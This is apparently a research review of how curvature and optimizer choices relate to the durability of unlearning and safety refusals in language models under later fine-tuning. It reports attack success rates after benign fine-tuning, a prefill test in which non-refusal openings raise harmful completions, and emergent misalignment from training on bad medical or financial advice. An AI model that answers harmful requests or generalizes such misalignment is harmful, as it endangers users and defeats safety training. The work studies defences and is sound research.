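In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that optimizers using less information about the loss often made unlearning more durable. They compared Adam with Sophia, which also uses estimates of curvature, and with sign-based optimizers, which keep only the sign of each weight's update. The coarsest was a zeroth-order optimizer, which computes no gradients. It picks a random unit vector u, compares the loss at θ + μu and θ − μu, where θ is the model's weights and μ is a small number, and moves the weights towards the point with the lower loss. They also tried a hybrid that alternates between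 Adam and the zeroth-order method.

The table shows the results of using NPO to remove the contents of the Harry Potter books from a 7-billion-parameter model. The recall columns measure how well the model could reproduce passages from the books. The knowledge columns are based on its answers to questions about the books, and the last two columns on its answers to questions about related material that the model was meant to keep.

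| Optimizer | Recall | Recall after 4-bit quantization | Knowledge of books | Knowledge of books after relearning | Related knowledge | Related knowledge after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 99.8 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 36.8 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Adam | 0 | 48.5 | 0 | 34.8 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Adam with SAM | 0 | 30.0 | 0 | 22.5 | 35.2 | 46.0 |
| Sign-based SGD | 0 | 15.6 | 0 | 20.6 | 44.5 | 42.0 |
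| Sign-based Adam | 0 | 30.7 | 0 | 25.8 | 35.9 | 52.5 |
| Zeroth-order | 20.7 | 16.2 | 23.9 | 16.4 | 36.6 | 21.1 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54.8 | 38.5 |

With Adam, relearning undid nearly all of the removal, since the model that had never unlearned anything scored only 36.8 after the same retraining. The hybrid stayed at zero in both tests, but it did less well at removing news articles. With NPO, the hybrid's model scored 32.0 on knowledge of the articles after relearning, compared with 50.0 for Adam's. With another unlearning method, the scores were 40.0 for the hybrid and 48.2 for Adam.

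Lang and colleagues tested Sophia only under quantization, where knowledge removal with Sophia held up even worse than with Adam. Sign-based optimizers were more reliable against quantization than against relearning, where they beat Adam only occasionally. The two test flatness differently, because quantization rounds every weight without regard to the loss, whereas relearning moves the weights in directions that restore the knowledge.

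The zeroth-order result may partly reflect damage to the model, since a model that has trouble learning anything will also be slow to relearn what it lost. Removal was incomplete before relearning began, and relearning cut the model's score on related knowledge from 36.6 to 21.1. The hybrid had a milder form of this problem, with its score falling from 54.8 to 38.5, while Adam's fell by less than three points.

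The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using less information, because the optimizers also differed in their settings. The researchers searched learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for the zeroth-order and hybrid runs, but only from 0.000005 to 0.00001 for Adam. On the books data, the zeroth-order and hybrid runs lasted up to 1,000 steps, while Adam made one pass over the data. A higher learning rate in the installing stage should favour flatter solutions, and Lang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it helps unlearning survive quantization.

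Their explanation for the zeroth-order method is that it minimizes a smoothed loss, averaged over small random moves of the weights. Expanding this average to second order gives

L(θ) + ½μ² × (average curvature over all directions).

The smoothing penalizes curvature, but very weakly if only a few directions out of billions are steep. The noisier updates or the higher learning rate may therefore explain more of the result than the smoothing does.

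Lang and colleagues, who also did not measure sharpness, blended the weights of two unlearned models in varying proportions and checked whether the unlearning scores stayed steady. The scores stayed steady when they blended Adam's model with those from the sign-based optimizers, but not with the one from the zeroth-order method. The researchers take this as evidence that the zeroth-order method reaches a different region of the loss. But on the books data, Adam's model scored 0 for knowledge and the zeroth-order model scored 23.9, so the score would have to change between them whether or not they were in different regions.

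### Flattening only the weights that matter for safety

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, measured curvature in a model trained to give safe answers. Their method applies SAM during preference training but perturbs only the 1% of neurons most closely related to safety. They find these neurons by training a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe responses using the model's internal activations, then choosing the neurons whose outputs align best with the classifier.

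The table shows the share of unsafe answers LLaMA-3-8B gave after different forms of DPO training, averaged over four sets of requests unlike the training data. Two judge models scored the answers.

| Perturbed neurons | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 28.8% | 16.9% |
| Random | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| All | 26.8% | 15.1% |
| Related to safety | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Perturbing only the safety-related neurons worked slightly better than perturbing all of them, but both gains are small. On requests like the training data, the selective version had no clear advantage over ordinary DPO. The paper's main results show much larger gains, but the versions tested there appear to build on Dr.DPO, a DPO variant designed for unreliable preference labels. Dr.DPO removes most unsafe answers by itself.

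The largest Hessian eigenvalue within the safety-related weights was 15.0 after DPO, 9.5 after Dr.DPO and 6.2 with selective perturbation. Under the quadratic estimate, lowering the curvature from 9.5 to 6.2 lets those weights move about 23% further before the loss rises by the same amount. Further training would also change other weights, which this measurement doesn't cover.

Yang and colleagues tested unfamiliar requests and mislabelled training data, but their main experiments did not include further fine-tuning. The unlearning studies tested durability without measuring the relevant curvature. Neither line of work shows that a measured drop in sharpness makes a behaviour last longer.

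### What each method costs

| Method | Extra computing | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh solutions | Sampling eight correct solutions per problem instead of one | No loss of accuracy at hand-off on competition maths |
| Early exposure | Little within a planned pretraining run | Requires access to pretraining; weaker at hand-off if data are limited |
| Replay while installing | A third more steps if a quarter of the data is replayed | Requires earlier data or a substitute |
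| SAM in unlearning | 1.9 to 2.6 times Adam's running time | Two points of general knowledge with NPO on the biology task |
| Hybrid optimizer in unlearning | Up to 26% more time than Adam | Between 4.5 points lower and 2.8 points higher on general tests |
| Selective perturbation | One extra gradient computation on some steps | Requires examples labelled safe or unsafe |

Replay during the later run also needs little data. When Sheikh replaced 2 of every 32 instruction examples with the drilled model's original solutions, the drilled model's extra loss fell from 13.1 points to 1.1. But this works only if whoever runs the later training has those solutions and chooses to use them. A developer who releases a model for others to fine-tune can't count on that, so they have to make the behaviour durable before release.

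For such a developer, varying the training examples looks like the best first step when the model already has the underlying skill. It leaves the optimizer and the number of updates unchanged, and it is the only method in the table that prevented nearly all the damage from ordinary instruction tuning. SAM is harder to justify on present evidence, because it roughly doubles the compute needed to install the behaviour and its clearest benefits are in unlearning. Early exposure may suit a behaviour that is new to the model, where fresh solutions gave no protection, but only if the developer plans for it before pretraining.

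## Which behaviours are lost first, and which can be recovered

The same further training can remove one behaviour and leave another almost intact. To compare behaviours, Guo and colleagues gave some copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training, and trained others on science questions or on questions about news articles. They then trained every copy on 100 harmless Alpaca examples for five passes. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model did not answer, the percentage of science questions it got right, and a score for how closely its answers about the news articles matched the correct ones.

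| Behaviour | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, 256 safety examples | 100 | 14.3 | 100 | 27.6 |
| Refusals, about 10,000 safety examples | 100 | 40.4 | 100 | 32.5 |
| Science questions | 90.9 | 77.4 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| News questions | 46.2 | 39.8 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

Refusals declined by far the most, but the run also damaged other abilities. In the Llama model without extra safety training, the MMLU score fell from 68.6 to 55.0. Guessing gives 25, so the model lost almost a third of its score above chance. The Alpaca examples also affect refusals more directly than science, because every example trains the model to start answering straight away, which competes with starting an apology, while few contradict a scientific fact.

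*CapTrack* (2026) found a similar order after post-training on legal and medical material. Robustness and default behaviours deteriorated most, and tests of general knowledge missed much of the damage. A model's default behaviour therefore seems to change sooner than its knowledge. Instruction fine-tuning caused the most forgetting in every group of abilities, while DPO caused little.

### Why a flat starting point did not protect refusals

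A flat behaviour loss at hand-off did not make refusals durable in this comparison. Safety training had made the refusal loss about a hundred times flatter, so under the quadratic estimate the weights could move ten times as far before doing the same damage.

The models gained far less protection than that. Guo and colleagues ran the test on both models with both Alpaca and Dolly. In all four cases, the model with 256 extra safety examples answered more harmful requests than the one with none. For Llama on Alpaca, the attack success rate was 85.7% with the 256 examples and 75.4% without them. The models with about 10,000 extra examples did better than those with none in three of the four cases, but by at most 16 percentage points.

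This is probably because the low curvature at hand-off mainly reflected the model's confidence in refusing, not how far the weights could move before that confidence dropped. Flatness could still protect a behaviour if the loss stayed flat along the whole path of the later run, but measuring curvature at the starting point can't establish that.

Two other parts of the curvature account, concentration and location, hold up better. Refusal curvature lay in fewer directions than the curvature for science questions, especially near the output. In one of the last layers, before safety training, the top direction held 72% of the refusal curvature, compared with 22% for science questions. A run that happens to move along those few directions can therefore do a lot of harm. As for location, after the 100 Alpaca examples, the curvature of the refusal loss had risen 11.2-fold in an output matrix of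 the last layer, while the middle layers had become even flatter. The corresponding rise for science questions was 1.2-fold.

Guo and colleagues think this sharpening makes refusals fragile. But they measured it after the refusals had failed, so it could be a result of the failure. Less confident refusals produce larger gradients, which raise the curvature. That effect should tend to appear in every layer, though, so it doesn't easily explain why only the last layers sharpened.

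Training on even the examples with the least gradient conflict broke refusals, but the amount of conflict sometimes affected how badly. For the Llama model with 256 safety examples, choosing the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety lowered the attack success rate from 83.0% to 54.2%. But with another selection method and the more heavily trained model, the rate rose from 63.4% to 70.6%.

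### The safety basin

Another way to estimate durability is to change the weights at random and see when the behaviour fails. Peng, Chen and colleagues did this for four open chat models (*Navigating the Safety Landscape*, 2024). They chose a random direction, scaled it to the size of the weights in each layer, and counted harmful answers to 80 test requests as they moved the weights along it. Safety hardly changed within a region around the original weights, which they call the safety basin, but collapsed almost immediately outside it.

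Their VISAGE score measures the basin by randomly changing the weights, by up to half their size, and averaging the share of requests that the model handles safely. Llama-2-7b-Chat scored 85 and Vicuna-7B 73, and Llama 2 also kept slightly more of its refusals after further training. However, this test covered only two models and used openly harmful data. The score also depends on the prompt. When Peng and colleagues removed the default instructions that precede each conversation, one Mistral model's score fell from 74 to 21 with the same weights.

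Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, extended the method to general knowledge, mathematics and coding. They found a basin for each, and larger models had wider basins. Peng and colleagues had instead seen capabilities decline gradually from the starting point. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Peng and colleagues' use of log-probabilities, which change smoothly, whereas the share of correct answers can stay level while the model's margin shrinks.

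Basin width did not correctly predict how long refusals would last in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In both models, the safety basin was as wide as the one for general knowledge, and the coding basin was narrower. (In a Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower than the one for general knowledge.) Based on these widths, refusals in Llama and Qwen should last about as long as general knowledge and longer than coding. But in Guo and colleagues' experiments on the same two models, refusals collapsed long before general knowledge did.

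A rough calculation suggests that the forecast fails because of the direction of the weight changes. Chen and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B, and it still responded safely to at least 90% of their test requests. The run on 100 Alpaca examples had only 25 updates, at a learning rate of 0.00005. If it used Adam, a weight would normally move by at most 25 × 0.00005 = 0.00125, less than half the typical random change. Yet after this run, the Qwen models gave harmful answers to about two thirds of the test requests. The two studies used different requests and judges, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

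Chen and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. The basin was narrower in the direction that training on Alpaca moved Qwen than in random directions. It was about as wide toward an official long-context version of the same model as it was in random directions. They suggest that benign fine-tuning does no more harm than random noise, but they use "benign" only for training on data similar to the original data, so the claim doesn't cover a later run on Alpaca.

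They also prove a lower limit on how well a model performs after any fine-tuning, provided that random noise is added to its weights. If the noisy model scores p before fine-tuning, the noise has standard deviation σ, and fine-tuning moves the weights a distance r, the score afterwards is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score falls to 50% at a distance of about 0.004. The first Adam step in a 7-billion-parameter model can have a length of about 1.7 without warm-up, over 400 times as far, so the guarantee says almost nothing about full fine-tuning.

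Resistance to random noise may still be useful for comparing general abilities. Chen and colleagues pretrained a 127-million-parameter model while adding noise to its weights. It had a wider basin than models pretrained with AdamW or SAM, and it lost less when they fine-tuned it on Alpaca.

### Where the refusal is lost inside the model

To find out what had changed in the Llama model, Guo and colleagues looked at its activations just before it produced the first token of an answer. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to show which tokens already score highest there. At each layer they subtracted the highest compliance-token score from the highest refusal-token score.

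In the safety-trained model, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers. After the Alpaca training, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher. The model still produced a signal to refuse, but the signal to answer was stronger.

Guo and colleagues then tested cause and effect with activation patching. They ran both models on the same harmful request, copied the activation at one layer from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, and ran the rest of the fine-tuned model's computation. Patching the final layer restored 96.9% of the difference between the two models' refusal margins. Patching in the other direction removed the safety-trained model's preference for refusing.

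The 96.9% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Only a rescaling and the output matrix come after the final layer, so replacing that layer's activation replaces nearly everything that determines the first token. The result would be close to 100% wherever in the network the damage lay. Patches at earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that the later layers turned the repaired signal back into compliance. But those layers also read from earlier prompt tokens, which the patch left unchanged, so this doesn't show that the damage was confined to the last layers.

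### How LoRA and adaptive SAM weaken in longer runs

If sharpening in the last layers causes the damage, gentler updates should reduce it. Guo and colleagues tried LoRA and adaptive SAM, which scales SAM's perturbation to the size of each weight. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the three versions of each model.

| Later run | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 5,000 examples | Qwen, 100 examples | Qwen, 5,000 examples |
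|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 73.6% | 71.2% | 67.8% | 61.6% |
| Adaptive SAM | 61.0% | 61.7% | 25.3% | 48.9% |
| LoRA | 12.6% | 44.9% | 2.4% | 15.7% |

Both methods protected refusals less well in the longer training run, though LoRA still protected them better than ordinary fine-tuning in all six models, and adaptive SAM in five. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to small changes that add up. When all weights were trained, the 5,000 examples required 1,250 updates, fifty times as many as in the short run. A method that halved the size of each update would still let the weights move up to 25 times as far as they did in the short run without protection.

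This explanation is hard to separate from the effects of other settings. The LoRA runs used a learning rate four times as high and larger batches, the adaptive SAM runs used smaller batches, and the researchers did not compare runs at equal later-run loss. The methods may therefore have preserved refusals partly by learning less from Alpaca. Adaptive SAM also flattens the later-run loss, whose curvature differs from that of the behaviour loss, so there is no direct reason to expect it to protect refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 examples reduced Llama's MMLU score to between 28 and 31, close to guessing, so the model had lost much more than its refusals.

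### Broad and narrow behaviours

Research on emergent misalignment suggests that training can favour behaviours that apply everywhere over those that apply only under a condition. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on harmful answers in one field, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Unlike ordinary further training, this training directly opposes safe behaviour. But the optimizer could reach either a general or a narrow solution, since both produce the bad medical advice.

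Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, note that experts had failed to predict the general outcome in a preregistered survey. To obtain the narrow solution for comparison, they added a penalty on any change in the model's answers about other fields. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to general questions. They then compared the two solutions on two measures, using trained vectors and LoRA matrices in a single layer:

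- **Efficiency** is the ability to reach a low training loss with a small change to the model. The researchers rescaled each trained change to a range of sizes and measured the loss at each. The general solution usually needed a smaller change to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was lower than the narrow solution's.
- **Stability** is how slowly the training loss rises when noise disturbs the trained change. They replaced the change x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, this turns x without altering its length. The narrow solution's loss rose faster as ε increased.

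When Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data, the narrow solution turned into the general one. The experiment doesn't show whether a preference for flat solutions caused this. It may have, because the stability test measures average curvature, but the general solution also had a lower training loss, so ordinary descent could have led there without one.

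One possible reason for the difference in loss is that a narrow solution has to detect when its condition applies, and even rare mistakes can raise its loss substantially. Suppose the general solution gives every target answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If the narrow solution matches it on 95% of the medical questions but misclassifies the other 5% as non-medical, and gives those target answers a probability of 0.001, its loss is 1.00.

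Refusal is also a conditional behaviour, because the model should answer unless a request is harmful. Harmless training data contain no examples of the exception, so a model that answers everything fits them at least as well as one that refuses harmful requests. If the model wrongly treats even a few of the harmless requests as harmful, training on them pushes it to weaken the exception. This would explain why harmfulness rose in *Safety Offset Learning* after training on harmless requests the model had tended to refuse. The link to emergent misalignment is only an analogy, but it suggests that a behaviour is most vulnerable when it is an exception to a simpler rule and the later data show only the rule.

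Soligo and colleagues also report that models trained on different harmful datasets learn the same internal direction for general misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) challenges this. Researchers identified the direction in a model trained on insecure code, then removed it from a copy of the same base model trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment increased, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. The broad behaviour that emerges may therefore depend on the subject and format of the training data.

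### A test of 29 learning-rate schedules

If optimizer settings could steer training towards narrower solutions, some learning-rate schedules should produce less general misalignment at the same training loss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried 29 schedules when training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice. In some, the learning rate declined smoothly, with or without restarts and with different lengths of warm-up, while in others it repeatedly rose and fell.

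Among pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, the largest gap in score was about 16 or 17 points out of 100 on 24 test questions. With hundreds of possible pairs and such a small test, the largest gap will be big by chance. On sets of 200 and 320 questions, it shrank to between 1.5 and 4.1 points. Training loss predicted the scores much better. Its correlation with alignment was 0.84 on the 320 questions, so the models that had learned the financial advice best tended to be the most misaligned.

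The result is evidence against steering by schedule alone, but Zhang and colleagues caution that they may not have found meaningfully different solutions. Schedules with the same peak learning rate had very similar loss curves. They tested only one model and one dataset, always with LoRA, and the data directly opposed the behaviour. Rofin and colleagues found that higher learning rates cause more forgetting at equal loss, but their runs used a wider range of learning rates, and their data did not oppose the abilities they measured, so the two results don't contradict each other.

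### Suppressed and erased behaviours

Further training can suppress a behaviour without erasing the knowledge behind it. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) calls this spurious forgetting, and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that accuracy measured at a single moment can't distinguish it from a real loss of knowledge.

A toy example shows the difference between suppressing a behaviour and erasing it. Suppose a model refuses a request when d × g > c, where d is how strongly it detects harm, g is the strength of the link from detection to refusal, and c is its tendency to answer. With d = 2, g = 1 and c = 1, it refuses. If later training suppresses the refusal by raising c to 2.5, increasing g to 1.3 is enough to restore it. If later training instead erases the refusal by reducing d to zero, no value of g will restore it, and the model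 has to learn to recognize harmful requests again.

The refusals that Guo and colleagues studied came back quickly. Training on 10 safety examples lowered the attack success rate to 0% after the run on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after the run on 5,000. General test scores mostly changed little, although accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell by 11 to 13 points in two cases.

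This is weaker evidence of suppression than it appears, because refusal is easy to learn from scratch. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues found that models learned a stock apology as quickly as an arbitrary sentence. Guo and colleagues did not try the same 10 examples on a model that had never had safety training, which would have been a fair control. A model can also score 0% by refusing everything, and their tests of general ability might not reveal this.

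The experiment with a fixed opening is more convincing. Starting each answer with an apology, without changing any weights, cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model trained on 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one trained on about 10,000. An apology might lead any model to refuse, but both models had the same opening and the same later training run, so the difference suggests that more of the longer safety training had survived.

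Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, also argue that further training leaves safety mechanisms largely intact. They measured each model's loss on 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on Dolly. In six models, the correlation between the two sets of losses was between 0.77 and 0.995, much higher than on ordinary instructions. But these high correlations don't show that refusals survived, because a correlation ignores any change that shifts all the losses equally. If the losses on three harmful texts fell from 8, 9 and 10 to 2, 3 and 4, the correlation would be 1, although the model had become far more likely to produce all three.

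Their method of restoring safety doesn't depend on this argument. It looks for a change in the weights that raises the loss on harmful examples as much as possible for a given rise in the loss on the fine-tuning task:

Δ = H⁻¹∇F,

where F is the loss on the harmful examples and H is the Hessian of the task loss. Dividing by the curvature makes the change largest where the task loss is flat. Suppose the task loss has curvature 100 in one weight and 1 in another, and F has a slope of 1 in both. The formula gives a change of 0.01 in the first weight and 1 in the second, which raises F by 1.01 and the task loss by about 0.5. A plain gradient step that cost the task as much would raise F by only 0.2. For real models, Bach and colleagues approximate H⁻¹ from a series of gradients and change only the LoRA weights.

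| Model | Harmful answers before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After restoration | Task loss after fine-tuning | Task loss after restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 1.5% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The restored models kept most of what they had learned from Dolly but did not fully regain their original safety. In a harder test that started each answer with a few words that were not a refusal, Llama 3.1 gave harmful completions 47.4% of the time before fine-tuning, 78.4% after it and 63.0% after restoration.

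Quick recovery can also be an artefact of the data used to test it. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once, but this turned out to be largely due to differences in response length. Refusals are often shorter than ordinary answers, so tests of recovered refusals could have the same problem.

Fast recovery is stronger evidence that a behaviour was suppressed rather than erased when the behaviour is hard to learn. Ten examples may be enough to teach a model to apologize, even if it never refused before. Sheikh's drilled model regained nearly all its lost reasoning in five updates, which is almost certainly too few to learn competition mathematics from scratch. Suppression is therefore well supported for reasoning and plausible for refusals. Without further training, though, a suppressed behaviour is as absent from the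 model's answers as an erased one.

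## Measuring curvature and testing whether a behaviour survived

Forecasting from curvature requires a way to measure curvature in a model with billions of weights and a test that could prove the forecast wrong. The table lists five curvature measures in use. A forward pass computes the loss on a batch of text, and a gradient pass also computes the loss's slope with respect to each weight.

| Measure | What it estimates | Approximate cost |
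|---|---|---|
| Top Hessian eigenvalue | Curvature in the steepest direction | Two gradient passes per iteration, for dozens or hundreds of iterations |
| Directional curvature | Curvature along the later run's weight change | Two gradient passes, or three forward passes |
| Output change under random noise | Total curvature over all directions | One forward pass per noise sample |
| Fisher eigenvalues by module | Curvature within each part of the network | One gradient per example, for about 100 examples |
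| Critical sharpness | How far the weights can move along an update before a loss rises | Five or six forward passes, once the update is known |

Each can use the behaviour loss, the later-run loss or the pretraining loss. For forecasting survival, the behaviour loss is the relevant one.

### The steepest direction

Finding the sharpness doesn't require storing the Hessian H, only multiplying it by vectors. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v, so for a small step ε

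Hv ≈ (∇B(θ + εv) − ∇B(θ − εv)) / 2ε.

Power iteration starts with a random vector v, replaces it with Hv rescaled to length 1, and repeats. Each multiplication by H stretches v most in the direction of greatest curvature, so v gradually turns towards that direction and the length of Hv approaches the sharpness.

Finding the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector v by the Hessian H can be slow. *Taming Curvature* (2026) points out that in d dimensions, a random vector starts with only about 1/√d of its length in the direction of highest curvature. For 7 billion weights, that is about one part in 84,000. If the two largest eigenvalues are 100 and 90 and v starts with equal parts of both directions, it takes 44 multiplications to reduce the second part to 1% of the first. Kalra and colleagues also note that exact calculations of Hv often fail with Flash Attention, a fast implementation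 of attention, because it usually lacks second derivatives.

The formula above avoids this problem because it uses only ordinary gradients. Granziol and Juarev (2026) used it in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* to estimate Hessian eigenvalues for models with up to 100 billion parameters. One Hessian-vector product took 22 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. The step ε must be small enough that the curvature stays nearly constant along it, but large enough that rounding errors don't dominate. With the best ε, Granziol and Juarev expect errors of around 0.00001 in 32-bit arithmetic, but around 0.01 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format.

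The main limitation of the top Hessian eigenvalue is that a later run may hardly move in the direction of highest curvature. Neural networks typically have a few large Hessian eigenvalues and a great many near zero, according to *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025). The top eigenvalue is therefore only an upper limit on the curvature a later run meets at the start.

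### The direction of the later run

Directional curvature is closer to what a forecast needs, but it requires the weight change Δ. Watts and colleagues took Δ from finished fine-tuning runs. Someone making a forecast can take it from a short pilot run instead. If u is Δ scaled to length 1, three values of the behaviour loss are enough:

(B(θ + ru) − 2B(θ) + B(θ − ru)) / r².

Granziol and Juarev prove that this formula gives a weighted average of the true curvature along the line, with the most weight at θ and none beyond a distance r. A longer step can therefore detect curvature that is low at the starting point but rises nearby. For a model that refuses with probability 0.99, the curvature with respect to the log-odds of refusing is 0.010. Measuring it with a step long enough to reduce that probability to 0.5 gives 0.032.

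The pilot's direction can still be wrong for the full run, because the path may turn later. Measuring Δ at several points in the pilot gives some warning of this.

### Random noise

Rofin and colleagues made their noise-based estimates of sharpness using noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001, and measured the change in next-token predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They averaged over 4,000 samples of pretraining text and ten draws of noise per batch. In Pythia-14M, which is small enough to calculate sharpness exactly, the estimate closely followed the true value during pretraining.

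For small noise, though, the result depends on the sum of the curvatures in all directions, so a few steep directions can go unnoticed. Suppose a model has one direction with curvature 1,000 and a million with curvature 0.01, for a total of 11,000. Doubling the steepest curvature would raise the noise estimate by only 9%. Refusals seem to depend on a few directions, so a noise test could easily miss a change that affects refusals.

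Rofin and colleagues also used this estimate to test directly whether lowering the learning rate sharpens a model, but they did not find the expected sharpening. They continued pretraining SmolLM3 3B for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Estimated sharpness followed a similar course in both runs and seemed to fall slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that a change in pretraining data disturbed it. The evidence that learning rate decay causes sharpening therefore still comes mainly from observations of existing checkpoints.

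### Fisher eigenvalues by module

Guo and colleagues made a separate Fisher estimate for each weight matrix, which can show where in the network a behaviour is vulnerable, unlike a single number for the whole network. They used 100 examples per behaviour and repeated the estimates with five random seeds to get confidence intervals for the changes after fine-tuning.

A Fisher matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so it will look concentrated in a few directions for any behaviour. Comparing it with the matrix for another task is more informative. By one rule of thumb, refusals had 8 important directions and science questions had 11, a modest difference.

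Separate matrices also leave out interactions between modules. Suppose a and b are weights in different modules and the behaviour loss is 50(a + b)². Each weight alone has a curvature of 100. When both move by equal amounts, the curvature is 200 if they move in the same direction and zero if they move in opposite directions. Granziol and Juarev found that Hessian approximations with this limitation can have errors as large as the quantity being estimated. Module-level eigenvalues are therefore better for locating a change than for predicting the total damage.

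### Critical sharpness and the choice of data

Kalra and colleagues define the critical learning rate as the smallest one at which a step along a given update would raise the loss. Critical sharpness is 2 divided by that rate. To find the rate, they double a trial learning rate until the loss rises, then halve the remaining interval four times. If the loss falls at 0.00004 and rises at 0.00008, the next trial is at 0.00006.

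For a quadratic loss and plain gradient descent, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian eigenvalues, weighted by the squared size of the gradient in each direction. If the eigenvalues are 100 and 1 and the corresponding gradient components are 1 and 3, critical sharpness is (100 + 9)/10 = 10.9, far below the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue) of 100. Critical sharpness can therefore stay level while sharpness rises, as happened early in full-batch training of a small image classifier.

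The earlier comparison of losses in OLMo-2 7B used a relative version of the curvature measure, which computes the update from one loss and measures its effect on another. Kalra and colleagues also used it to estimate how much pretraining data to mix in when training that model further on mathematics. The loss on web text limited the learning rate when the mix contained little web text, and the losses on mathematics and general knowledge limited it when the mix was almost all web text. At about 70% web text, where the curves crossed, the model could tolerate the highest learning rate without raising any of these losses.

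They then trained the model on a billion tokens at various data mixes and learning rates. The best compromise between school maths and general knowledge was about 60% web text with a learning rate of 0.00003. This is encouraging for a measurement that takes so little compute, but it is one comparison on one model, and the best compromise depends on how much each ability matters. For the full OLMo-2 data mix, the method's estimate is 60% web text rather than the 47% its developers used, but nobody has trained a model to check. The measurements also used batches about 60 times smaller than those in the original training, and Adam averages rebuilt over 100 steps because the originals were not available.

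Applying the relative version to refusals runs into a difficulty. A step of size η along an update u changes the behaviour loss by

−η(u·∇B) + ½η² uᵀHu.

If the first term is zero or positive, which happens at a minimum of the behaviour loss or when the gradients conflict, even the smallest step can raise the loss. The critical learning rate is then zero and the critical sharpness is infinite. If u·∇B is positive but tiny, a high critical sharpness may reflect weak agreement between the tasks rather than strong curvature. For refusals, it would be more useful to find the learning rate at which the behaviour loss has risen by a fixed amount, such as 0.1.

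### Why raw sharpness can mislead

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that sharpness can change when the model's outputs do not. Take a network with two layers of one weight each, whose output is w₂ × max(0, w₁x). Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves the output the same for every input x. But if the network should output 1 when x is 1, with loss ½(output − 1)², the sharpness at a perfect fit is w₁² + w₂²:

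| w₁ | w₂ | Output for x = 1 | Curvature in w₁ | Curvature in w₂ | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 100.01 |

Language models allow similar changes. In attention, which relates tokens to one another, scaling up the query weights and scaling down the key weights by the same factor leaves their product unchanged.

Adaptive sharpness avoids this problem by making each disturbance proportional to the size of the weight it changes. Raising both weights by 10% gives an output of 1.21 in either network. In their noise tests, Watts and colleagues similarly scaled the noise in each layer to the overall size of that layer's weights.

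The difference between the two networks does matter for survival, however. Suppose a later run trains both to output 1.1 and takes one step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01. The first network's output rises to 1.002 and the second's to 1.10. If each weight instead moves by 0.01, as in Adam's first step, the outputs rise to 1.02 and 1.10. The networks agree on every input at hand-off, and their equal adaptive sharpness would suggest that they are equally durable, but the same training changes the second more. The safest measure is therefore curvature along the later optimizer's update, multiplied by the squared length of that update.

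### Sharpness and generalization

Researchers have mostly studied sharpness as a predictor of generalization, meaning performance on new examples. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) found that even adaptive sharpness predicted it poorly. Among 56 image classifiers with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative. Among 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, the sharper ones did better on unusual kinds of images. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023), a theoretical study of small networks, found that the flattest solutions generalize in some cases but not in others.

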